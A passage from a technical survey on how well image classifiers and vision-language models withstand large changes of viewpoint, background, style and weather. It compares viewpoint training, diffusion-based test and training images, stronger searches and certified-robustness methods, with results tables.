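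The longer paper also gives a statistical guarantee for small changes of viewpoint. It uses randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many slightly different views of an object. If one label leads by enough, no small change of viewpoint can change the averaged answer, apart from a small chance that the sampled views were misleading. VIAT raised the average guaranteed range for ResNet-50 from 0.105 to 0.150 on the paper's scale, or from roughly 19 to 27 degrees of movement around the object if nothing else changes. The guarantee covers NeRF pictures and starts from an ordinary viewpoint, so it does not extend to the extreme angles that the search finds.

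### Views that do not show the class

Even when the object stays the same, an image from a new viewpoint may not fit its label. A mug seen from directly below looks like a disc and could just as well be a bowl. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. If many of the searched views are ambiguous in this way, they cause the same problem as generated images that no longer match their labels.

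Dong and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing easily recognizable objects and limiting the camera's range. The camera could circle an object completely, but its other two angles could vary only from −30 to 30 degrees and from 20 to 160 degrees. They considered the resulting pictures easy for people to recognize but did not report testing this with human judges.

Two results suggest that uninformative views are not the main cause of failure. Dong and colleagues cut the range of all three angles to a quarter, so that the camera could move at most 45 degrees to either side. They still found a viewpoint that fooled ResNet-50 for 79% of objects, compared with 96% for the full range. A ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT correctly labelled 83% of the searched views of objects it had never seen, so most of those views must contain enough information to identify the class. Some of the remaining 17%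 may not. Human labels for these views would show how many, and give a fair upper limit for ResNet-50's accuracy of 59.61%.

### From renderings to photographs

VIAT's gains were much smaller on photographs. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on several collections, using only the classes included in VIAT's training. ImageNet-V consists of 10,000 renderings made with ViewFool, and the last three collections contain photographs of objects taken from several sides.

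| Test images | Ordinary | Random viewpoints | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |

VIAT gained 50.6 points on renderings of its own test objects from viewpoints found by search, but only 0.7 to 8.5 points on photographs. On frames from ordinary videos of five kinds of object, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds, the gain was 1.5 points.

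One explanation is that few photographs show objects from the angles VIAT trains on, so there are few errors to correct. MIRO supports this, since it is the only one of the three photograph collections whose viewpoints surround the object in every direction, and it has by far the largest gain. The other explanation is that a classifier trained on renderings partly learns the traits of renderings, such as their smooth materials and often plain backgrounds. ImageNet-V is evidence that this is not the full explanation, since it also consists of renderings and VIAT gained only 10.8 points there. Measuring accuracy before and after VIAT training, on photographs of the same objects from ordinary and searched viewpoints, would distinguish the two explanations.

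### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pictures paired with text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each possible label, without training on those labels. Such models are trained on far more pictures than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but their accuracy still falls on viewpoints found by search. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, a large CLIP model had 81.96% accuracy on photographs from the 100 ImageNet classes and 48.49% on ImageNet-V+.

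VIAT is slow for models of this size. Training a ResNet-50 with 1,000 objects takes around 400 hours on a graphics processor, according to *Omniview-Tuning* (2024). The newer method that Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduce in that paper needs no rendering during training. They collected 4.6 million pictures of about 95,000 objects, some rendered and some from real videos, and used another model to caption them. They gave that model each object's class, because it also misnamed objects seen from odd angles.

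Before each pass through the data, Omniview-Tuning converts every picture into the model's internal list of numbers, its embedding z. It finds a weighted centre for each object's embeddings and selects the five views farthest from it. Training then pulls those views towards the centre while continuing to match pictures with captions:

$$\min_\theta\Big[L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\max_{|O_i|=5}\sum_i\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\big(d(z_{ij},\bar{z}_i)+m,\,0\big)\Big]$$

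Here z̄ᵢ is the centre for object i, Oᵢ is the set of selected views, d is a distance and m is a fixed margin. The search only selects from existing pictures. To preserve what the model has already learned, training adjusts a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed.

The table gives the percent accuracy of two versions of CLIP before and after the training. B/32 is a small network and L/14 a large one. OOD-CV contains photographs of objects in unusual poses.

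| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V+ | OOD-CV poses | MIRO | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 66.5 → 67.8 | 37.1 → 59.5 | 46.9 → 52.8 | 33.0 → 35.4 | 53.6 → 45.8 |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 52.4 → 57.3 | 42.3 → 50.0 | 63.2 → 61.9 |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 79.1 → 77.7 | 66.4 → 75.4 | 58.9 → 57.0 | 48.1 → 46.4 | 68.9 → 64.4 |

The largest gains are on ImageNet-V+, but this test favors the trained models because their training pictures include renderings of objects from the collection used to make it. Both OpenCLIP models also improved on photographs. MetaCLIP L/14, the strongest of the three before this training, got slightly worse on both sets of photographs, so its apparent gain in robustness to viewpoint comes entirely from tests on renderings.

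The average loss in other abilities is small, as Ruan and colleagues say, but the small OpenCLIP model loses 10.8 points on CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnails in 100 classes, and 10.7 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The gains on ImageNet itself may come partly from the ImageNet photographs in the training mixture.

Choosing the farthest views added little to the benefit of training. Across four viewpoint tests, the small OpenCLIP model averaged 42.8% before training, 51.9% after training on randomly chosen pairs of views, and 52.6% with the full method, so random pairs gave about 93% of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training pictures and from teaching the model that different views show the same object.

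Viewpoint training again helped more on renderings than on photographs when CLIP supplied the visual input for LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. With the smaller version of LLaVA, the share of descriptions that named the object acceptably rose from 32.1% to 41.0% on the renderings of ImageNet-V+, but only from 58.7% to 59.1% on photographs of unusual poses. Two versions of CLIP with pixel-bounded adversarial training did worse than the original on both, at about 23% and 50%, so resistance to faint noise evidently does not provide resistance to changes of viewpoint.

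None of these experiments tested a classifier on classes left out of its viewpoint training. They show varying success with new objects of the classes included in that training, but not whether learning to recognize chairs from any side helps a classifier with, say, a kind of tool that was left out.

Recent tests suggest that newer models still have this weakness. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well the internal features of several large vision models, including DINOv3 and CLIP, match the parts of a scene across views. Every model got worse as the angle between the views grew, with the biggest drops between 15 and 30 degrees. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked vision-language models to judge from pictures how far a task had progressed. Most did substantially worse when the pictures came from different viewpoints. Prompting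 strong models such as GPT-5 to reason step by step helped only modestly, and often reduced their accuracy when the viewpoint stayed the same. Both tasks depend on recognizing the same things from a new angle, though neither is classification.

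## Testing and training with text-guided image generation and editing

Training against new viewpoints required many pictures of each object, and AdvMix needed a generator trained on faces. A text-guided generator takes less preparation because the same model can produce "a school bus in heavy fog", a plate in the grass or a dog on a beach from a written description. Researchers have used such models both to test classifiers and to train them.

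### How a diffusion model makes and edits a picture

Engineers train a diffusion model by mixing captioned pictures with random noise and teaching a network to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. At any step it can also skip ahead and estimate the finished picture:

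$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\xi_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)}{\sqrt{\xi_t}}$$

Here x_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the text, ε_θ is the predicted noise, and ξ_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture is picture. The estimate is blurry at first and sharpens as the noise disappears.

Text-guided editing starts from an existing photograph. One simple method, SDEdit, adds noise to the photograph without completely obscuring it, then uses a new text prompt to guide the removal of the noise. The broad layout tends to remain, while the details change to fit the prompt.

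In 2019, changing the background or weather in an image required a generator trained for that particular change. Robey and colleagues had to find photographs of snow, and a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms could generate little else. Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of the work below, learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Not Just Pretty Pictures* that a user now only has to describe a change in words, without programming it or training a generator for it. Someone still has to check that the new picture shows the right class.

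### Testing a classifier with edited photographs

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole test. One of their examples is a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, which a ResNet-50 correctly labels "dog sled". The test goes as follows:

1. **Caption the photograph.** A captioning model writes a description that mentions the huskies.
2. **Change one phrase.** A language model replaces "husky" with "schnauzer". It may change the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photograph could become a sculpture), but only one of these at a time. The program discards a new phrase if its meaning is too close to the class name or to the phrase it replaces.
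3. **Edit the picture.** Stable Diffusion finds noise and settings from which it can rebuild the photograph, then generates it again with the new caption.
4. **Filter.** The program tries several editing strengths and uses CLIP to check that the change in the picture matches the change in the caption. It discards edits that fail.
5. **Classify.** ResNet-50 no longer labels the picture "dog sled". Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in its training photographs.

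The test covered 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on the object's surroundings. The table gives accuracy for four networks. For the third row, a simpler program replaced a random word in the caption.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Rebuilt, no edit | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
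| Random word changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| LANCE edits | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

The second row gives accuracy on the rebuilt photographs, a check that Gowal and colleagues did not report for faces. Rebuilding them barely lowered accuracy, so flaws in the inversion cannot explain the drops of 4.2 to 8.0 points in the last row.

Edits that made the original label wrong might explain a good part of these accuracy drops, though. Fifteen people examined 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. In one failure, the label was "space bar", but the edit had turned the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. Prabhu and colleagues argue that such cases are too rare to matter much. But if 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier would seem to lose five points, more than ConvNeXt lost.

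The drops are also small because LANCE does not search for the worst edit. The language model selects phrases without using the classifier, so the last row is an average over plausible edits.

### When the words bring other changes with them

A text prompt can change more of an image than intended. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier labelled only 2% of them correctly. Almost all the generated plates were empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and this caused more of the errors than the grass did.

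To fix this, they taught the generator a new word for each ImageNet class. The method, Textual Inversion, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, until the word reproduces the training photographs of that class. With the new word for "plate", classification accuracy was 90% on ordinary pictures, 75% on plates in the grass, and 6% when they asked for empty plates. They confirmed that the missing food caused the drop by photographing real plates, with and without food, on a table and on grass.

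Without that investigation, grass would have seemed to be the cause of the 73-point drop. The same mistake could affect training, because a classifier trained on the "in the grass" pictures might mostly learn what empty plates look like.

Vendrow and colleagues generated test images for 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, style and attributes. They found that networks with higher accuracy on ordinary generated images were also more accurate on images with new backgrounds, but their advantage was much smaller in new lighting, such as dusk.

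### Keeping only the hard images

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generates images by combining 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A large CLIP model correctly classified 94% to 96% of these images, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. A typical text-generated image is therefore fairly easy to classify, perhaps because the generator produces a large, clear object.

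They then kept only images that four chosen networks all got wrong, and had people remove those that did not show their class. That left 4,835 images. ResNet-101, which was not one of the four, had 67.66% accuracy on ImageNet and 12.64% on these. The score would be easy to misread as a sign that diffusion images are exceptionally difficult. Zhang and colleagues also selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, as a control:

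| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

The selected photographs were harder than the selected generated images, so selection accounts for the low scores. The generator is useful because it can supply as many candidates as the tester wants, each with a known background or material.

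LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, were tested on an easier task than CLIP, which helps explain why they look far more robust in this table. They chose between the correct class and one wrong class, so guessing would score 50%, and LLaVA did no better than that on ImageNet-D.

Dünkel and colleagues measured how classifiers respond as a change gets gradually stronger, rather than selecting images that classifiers get wrong. Their benchmark has 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes, covering 14 kinds of weather and style at five levels of strength. This let them find each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but most failures for cartoon style came at strength 1.5. They note that this may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which is arguably a fair label for a cartoon.

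The ranking of the more than 40 classifiers tested depended on the kind and strength of the change. For painting style, one vision transformer lost the least accuracy under weak changes but more than its rivals under strong ones. Training also mattered. Averaged over all changes, a standard vision transformer's errors rose 93% as much as those of the baseline, AlexNet. For DeiT3, a transformer of the same size with a newer training recipe, the figure was 61%.

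### Searching for failures during generation

The tests so far generate images first and look for failures afterwards. Hu and colleagues let the classifier influence the picture while the diffusion model is still making it. Their method, InSUR, looks ahead at each of the later steps, forecasting the finished picture in at most four jumps. It adjusts the noisy picture so that the classifier does worse on the forecast, and then takes the next ordinary step:

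$$x_{t-\Delta}=s\Big(\arg\max_{x'_t}\;L\big(f(g(x'_t)),y\big)\Big)$$

Here s is an ordinary denoising step, g is the forecast, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. In practice the maximum is approximate, and the search stops as soon as the forecast fools the classifier convincingly enough. A limit keeps the result close to the image that ordinary denoising would have produced. That unaltered image also provides a partial check on the label, because if a classifier labels it correctly and the two images look very similar, the altered one probably still shows the class.

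Hu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to guide a search for image changes that fool classifiers, such as adding fog around a castle or changing the lighting on a jellyfish. Six networks misclassified an average of 62% of the altered images whose originals they had classified correctly. This figure counts confusing a great white shark with a tiger shark as an error. The share fell to 48% when the networks only had to identify broader categories.

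In a small test with four kinds of vehicle, the images also misled Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, 35% of the time, although the search had used only a small CLIP model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the most recent general-purpose model tested in these studies. Much stronger models have appeared since, and their failure rates could be far lower.

### Training on random edits

Yuan and colleagues studied the simplest way to train with text-guided images, which is to edit each image several times and add the results to the training set. They used four datasets, each with the same classes in several styles or settings. PACS, for example, has art paintings, cartoons, sketches and photographs. They trained on one style and tested on the others. They made three to five edits of each image before training, using prompts chosen without regard to what the classifier did poorly on. The table gives ResNet-50's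 accuracy on the styles not used in training. PixMix, which mixes images with abstract patterns, had the highest average accuracy of the ten older methods.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.96% | 61.94% | 69.95% | 25.26% | 54.78% |
| PixMix | 67.12% | 61.43% | 69.48% | 25.53% | 55.89% |
| Random text-guided edits | 76.43% | 64.66% | 71.12% | 31.94% | 61.04% |

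A gain of six points is large for this kind of test, but the prompts named the test styles, so the classifier had been trained on imitation sketches before it was tested on real ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the PACS experiment without edits in the style of the test pictures. Accuracy fell only from 76.43% to 76.03%, still seven points above the best older method, so naming the test style in the prompts was not essential.

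A second control is less favourable to editing. Stable Diffusion learned from billions of web pictures, which surely included many sketches of elephants. Yuan and colleagues used the same simple prompts to retrieve real pictures from that training collection. On OfficeHome, this worked better than any kind of generation or editing. It was nearly as good as the best generated images on PACS, but did worse on NICO++ and DomainNet. Much of the benefit may therefore come from access to a vast collection of pictures, with the generator serving as a compact substitute that takes up about 8 gigabytes instead of more than 200 terabytes.

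Training on images generated from text alone also tended to work better than training on images edited with SDEdit. Preserving the original photograph seems to matter less in training than in testing, where an edit isolates the effect of one change.

These comparisons measure accuracy on new styles but not clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured both. They continued training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and added either 111,098 generated images or, as a control, the same number of ImageNet photographs, with equal numbers in each class.

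| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| Photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Generated | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training with generated images rather than photographs lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 1.3 points. The 17-point lead on ImageNet-D is less impressive, because the same generator made the training and test images from the same lists of backgrounds, textures and materials. The photographs were also a weak control in one respect, because they came from ImageNet, which was already in the training mixture. Adding them probably repeated images already in the mixture and gave the tested classes more weight.

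The generated images in this experiment were easy ones that the selecting networks had classified correctly, so the result shows that varied backgrounds can help without selecting hard images. Zhang and colleagues did not train on hard images for comparison.

Dünkel and colleagues report that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on their benchmark images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, by more than 10%. They based eight of the benchmark's 14 changes on styles in ImageNet-R, so this test, too, uses styles similar to those in the training images.

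### Choosing images that the classifier finds hard

The best evidence for choosing difficult images comes from Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. They trained classifiers entirely on generated images, starting with a random set. Whenever accuracy on real validation photographs stopped improving, the program generated more images and steered them towards those on which the classifier was unsure. The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the classifier's output for the estimated finished picture:

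$$H=-\sum_y f(y\mid\hat{x}_0)\,\log f(y\mid\hat{x}_0)$$

Entropy is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. At each denoising step, the program changed the image slightly in the direction that raised the entropy. This is gentler than adversarial training, because an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong has a high loss but low entropy, so the method does not favour it. The method can still favour bad images, since an image halfway between two classes also has high entropy.

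Training on 640,000 steered images gave higher accuracy on ImageNet than training on 13 million random ones for the same number of steps. In a smaller experiment on 100 classes, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues first trained on 130,000 random images and then added another 130,000, either random or steered. Moderate steering did better than random generation, but strong steering lowered accuracy again, which they attribute to harmful outliers. In their mathematical analysis of a simple linear classifier, accuracy also rises as training concentrates on examples near the boundary between classes, but falls if training keeps too few of the others.

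The kinds of images that were difficult for the classifier also changed during training. Early on, steering produced school buses in odd colours or grey tones, and later in unusual shapes and from unusual viewpoints. A fixed set of hard images would have become outdated, which supports the adversarial training practice of searching for new ones as the classifier changes.

Longer training runs allow a comparison with real photographs. The 64 million random images come from an earlier study with a different training setup, so they are a reference point rather than a strict control.

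| Training images | Clean | New ImageNet-style photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6% | 70.9% | 44.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 64 million random generated | 54.0% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| 9.1 million generated, with steering | 55.1% | 49.3% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 13.4% |

Classifiers trained on steered images scored 12.6 points higher on renditions than those trained on real photographs, but training on random generated images already gave a 7.9-point advantage. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the generator learned about paintings and cartoons. Training on real photographs was far better on every test with photographs, so few people with a million labelled photographs would replace them with steered images. The experiment does not show whether adding steered images to real photographs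 would help.

### Why full adversarial training is rare

Full adversarial training would repeat a search through the diffusion process for every photograph on every pass through the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest that InSUR could generate images for adversarial training, but they did not train a classifier on them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses a different approach.

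That 2026 paper uses diffusion models to generate extra images for adversarial training, and also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements, but does not use the diffusion model to search for edits that make the classifier fail.

Computation is the most obvious obstacle. A pixel attack runs the classifier a few times per image. A search through a diffusion model also has to run the generator, which takes many steps, and an exact gradient has to pass back through all of them. Hu and colleagues timed several methods on one RTX 4090 graphics processor:

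| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Pixel attack on a finished image | 1.4 |
| VENOM, which alters the picture during generation | 3.1 |
| InSUR | 7.3 |
| SD-NAE, which optimizes through the whole generation process | 24.4 |

At these speeds, a single processor would take about 109 days with InSUR, or about a year with SD-NAE, to make one altered version of each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Twenty passes, the number that Gowal and colleagues used for faces, would take about six years with InSUR. This much computation is impractical for most university laboratories, but a company with a thousand such processors could finish in a few days.

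Entropy steering takes much less compute because it works from the one-step estimate of the finished picture. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that a steered image takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one. Even if all 640,000 of their images had needed steering, generating them would have taken about as much compute as generating 1.2 million random images. That is less than a tenth of the 13 million random images that their set outperformed. Generating a large pool and keeping the images the classifier was least certain about took about five times as much compute as steering for similar accuracy.

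Checking labels also means generating extra images to replace those that fail. In the tests by Vendrow and colleagues, 80% of the images "in the grass" passed an automatic filter for class and setting, but only 60% of those "in the water" did. These images weren't meant to be difficult, and an adversarial search would probably lose more. The search could also fool a filter that uses CLIP, which is itself a network with weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues found that filtering with CLIP brought no consistent benefit for random edits, but a worst-case search is much more likely to produce wrong labels.

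For images generated from scratch, training on moderately hard ones has worked better than training on the same number of random ones for the same amount of time. These papers don't settle whether this also holds for edits of real photographs. Yuan and colleagues tested random edits without comparing them to harder ones, Zhang and colleagues trained only on easy images, and Hu and colleagues built a search for hard edits but no defence against them.

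## Whether the gains hold against stronger searches, unseen changes and real photographs

Most researchers tested their classifiers on the same kind of change they had used in training, often with the same search. The gains might shrink with a stronger search, a different kind of change, or new photographs.

### What a stronger search can find

A classifier fails on a photograph if it mislabels any altered version of it, but a search may miss that version. Reported worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better search can only lower. As shown earlier, the figure can also be too low if some images are altered so much that their original labels no longer apply.

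The simplest way to strengthen a search is to restart it from new random points, since each restart is another chance to find a failure. Suppose 60% of photographs have a version that fools the classifier, and one run has a 20% chance of finding it. One run then finds failures for 12% of the photographs, so the reported accuracy is 88%. Ten runs lower it to 46%, close to the true accuracy of 40%.

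Some failures are harder to find than others, so the accuracy measured by a search can level off well above the true accuracy. This happened when Engstrom and colleagues ran a gradient search on rotated digits. One warning sign is that accuracy barely falls when the search is allowed to make much larger changes, as in the digit experiment of Jalal and colleagues.

Attacks also get stronger when the search takes more steps. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared random snowfall with snowfall adjusted by a gradient search. The adjusted snowflakes were fainter but fooled the classifier more effectively than heavy random snow. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, who greatly expanded that paper in 2023, found that average accuracy across their models fell as the search ran longer.

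When a search combines several changes, their order matters too. For example, darkening a photograph and then raising its contrast gives a different result from raising the contrast first. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and uses gradients to choose their strengths and order. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet.

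| Training | Clean | Random order | Chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 31.2% | 20.6% |
| Pixel-bounded | 62.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Combined changes | 60.0% | 43.5% | 38.9% |

Choosing the order lowered every score but did not change how the classifiers ranked. Comparisons between classifiers may therefore be more reliable than the scores, unless one classifier has learned to block the search.

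A different generator makes different images, so it can reveal failures that no amount of searching with the first one would find. AdvMix's smile classifier withstood the search on 74.55% of test faces. If it scored the same against a second generator, it would withstand both searches on between 49.1% and 74.55% of the faces, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

### What a proof can add

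A proof that no allowed version of a photograph fools the classifier gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Ruan and colleagues used for changes of viewpoint. Each randomly altered copy of a photograph counts as one vote. If someone brightens the photograph slightly before this process, the range of random brightnesses shifts slightly too, so the votes cannot change much. When the random changes follow a bell curve with spread σ, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

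$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here p_A is a cautiously low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, based on random samples, and p_B is a high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the winner has 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. R is then about 0.26, or 65 levels out of 255, if no pixel value hits the end of the scale. That covers the 40-level brightening discussed at the start.

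*TSS* (2020) adapts smoothing to particular transformations. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, it reports a certified accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.4% on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier is guaranteed to label correctly across the whole range of rotations. The training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

The simple formula requires two changes in a row to equal one change of the same kind, as two shifts do. Pixelation and several kinds of blur do not meet this condition. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a second network to imitate such a transformation and add extra noise inside that network, which makes a similar proof possible. They reduce the guaranteed range to allow for errors in the imitation.

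They also attacked their smoothed classifiers with a gradient search. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with sizes on each transformation's own scale.

| Change | Size covered | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.4 | 82.5% | 85.9% | 9.6% |
| Rotation | 10° | 65.6% | 68.4% | 65.4% |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 45.3% | 49.2% | 38.2% |
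| Rotational blur | 10 | 39.7% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 25.0% | 25.5% | 16.6% |

Apart from sampling error, the smoothed classifier's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. These differ by at most 5.3 points, so the search missed few failures. But these transformations have only a few settings, and nobody has measured such a gap for AdvMix, which searches through thousands of numbers. Certified accuracy also drops sharply with more classes. For defocus blur, it was 89.2% on MNIST but 13.1% on CIFAR-100.

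Another approach applies to changes that a generator has learned. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) joins the generator and the classifier into one network. A program then tries to prove that the output stays correct for every latent code within distance δ. A proof of this kind has no sampling error. If the program finds a code that gives a wrong output, a person can look at the image and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

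The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the program certified, with 20 minutes allowed for each.

| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the program may have run out of time. Even δ = 0.5 is probably a mild change. Wong and Kolter, using their own generator, needed a limit of 2.7 to cover the closest quarter of real corruptions, though the two scales may differ. The method also works only on networks much smaller than a ResNet.

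Wu and colleagues trained one digit classifier against pixel noise and another with invariant risk minimization, which favours clues that work under several conditions. In ordinary testing, the two were almost equally accurate on sheared digits, at 79.5% and 78.7%. But at δ = 0.1, the program certified 73.8% of the images for the first and only 37.0% for the second.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these methods, which needs no generator. For each photograph, the method finds the 500 most similar ones in the training set and measures how they differ from one another. It then adds random noise mainly along the directions in which they differ, so the noise changes a face's skin tone, hair or mouth instead of making the image grainy. At the highest noise setting, certified accuracy for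 a smile classifier on CelebA was 86%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two methods' settings do not correspond to equal amounts of noise, which makes the difference look larger than it is.

The 86% counts every photograph with a guaranteed range above zero, however small. Niazi and colleagues used 100 samples per photograph, which limits the range to about 1.5 times the noise setting. The guarantee assumes that the noise keeps the shape calculated from the original photograph. Someone who receives only the altered photograph would have to calculate the shape from that one, and might get a different result.

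The learned variation includes altered smiles, and a smile classifier should change its answer if the smile disappears. The proof guarantees that the output stays the same without showing that it should, so some of the certified stability could be the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues warned about.

### Changes absent from training

Even a perfect search or proof covers only the changes that somebody thought to include. Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, training each classifier against one of eight attacks and testing it on the others. To score a classifier, they divided its accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a classifier trained against that attack, then averaged the results over six attacks, including fog, snow and warping.

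An ordinary classifier scored 14.0. Pixel-bounded training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 levels raised the score to 42.3, but a limit of 32 levels lowered it to 31.8. Meanwhile, the score for the ℓ∞ attack itself rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so stronger training had made the classifier more specialized. Training with an ℓ2 limit did better, peaking at 50.7.

Testing only small changes can also overstate how well training on one kind of change protects against another. Kang and colleagues found that one classifier trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist slight warping of the image, but this protection disappeared when they warped the image more.

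Kaufmann and colleagues' expanded benchmark covers all of ImageNet and averages accuracy over eight attacks, including snow, pixelation, wood-grain patterns and coloured polygons. They confirmed in a study with people that the images remained recognizable. A standard ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. ℓ∞ training raised this to 10.0% and ℓ2 training to 13.9%, but each lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points. Most of these attacks damage or cover a picture without altering the object's pose or surroundings, so the results are only indirect evidence about large semantic variations.

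Combining kinds of training helped more. On CIFAR-10, PixMix alone scored 15.0%, pixel-bounded training alone scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%. The combination also had higher clean accuracy than pixel-bounded training alone. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that learning to generate several kinds of pixel noise raised the score from 21.4% to 51.1%. The 21.4% baseline is oddly low, since they report 41% to 46% elsewhere for pixel-bounded training on CIFAR-10. The real advantage may be closer to five or ten points.

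Hsiung and colleagues show that testing one change at a time is not enough. Shifting only the hue cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 50.9%. Adding saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast in turn lowered it to 45.8%, 33.4%, 25.8% and 21.1%. Their own classifier, trained on combinations of these five changes, scored about the same as the ordinary one with hue alone (51.0%) but higher with all five (38.9%). Because it was tested on the same kinds of change it trained on, the result shows that robustness to combinations is possible, but not that it extends to new kinds of change.

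### What pixel-bounded training does for large changes

Pixel-bounded training is the most common kind of robustness training, so it matters whether it helps with large changes. The best evidence comes from Dunn and colleagues, who measured how large a change each classifier could withstand before it gave a chosen wrong label. They tested both coarse changes, such as to an object's shape, and fine changes, such as to its texture.

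The table combines their results for two pixel-trained networks with those of other studies. Higher numbers are better in every row, but the units differ.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary | Pixel-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues, fine changes | Size needed to fool | 7.4 | 141 and 102 |
| Dunn and colleagues, coarse changes | Size needed to fool | 89 | 33 and 29 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, eight attacks | Accuracy | 1.6% | 10.0% |
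| Hsiung and colleagues, colour and rotation | Accuracy | 20.6% | 9.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, sheared digits | Share certified | 62.4% | 73.8% |

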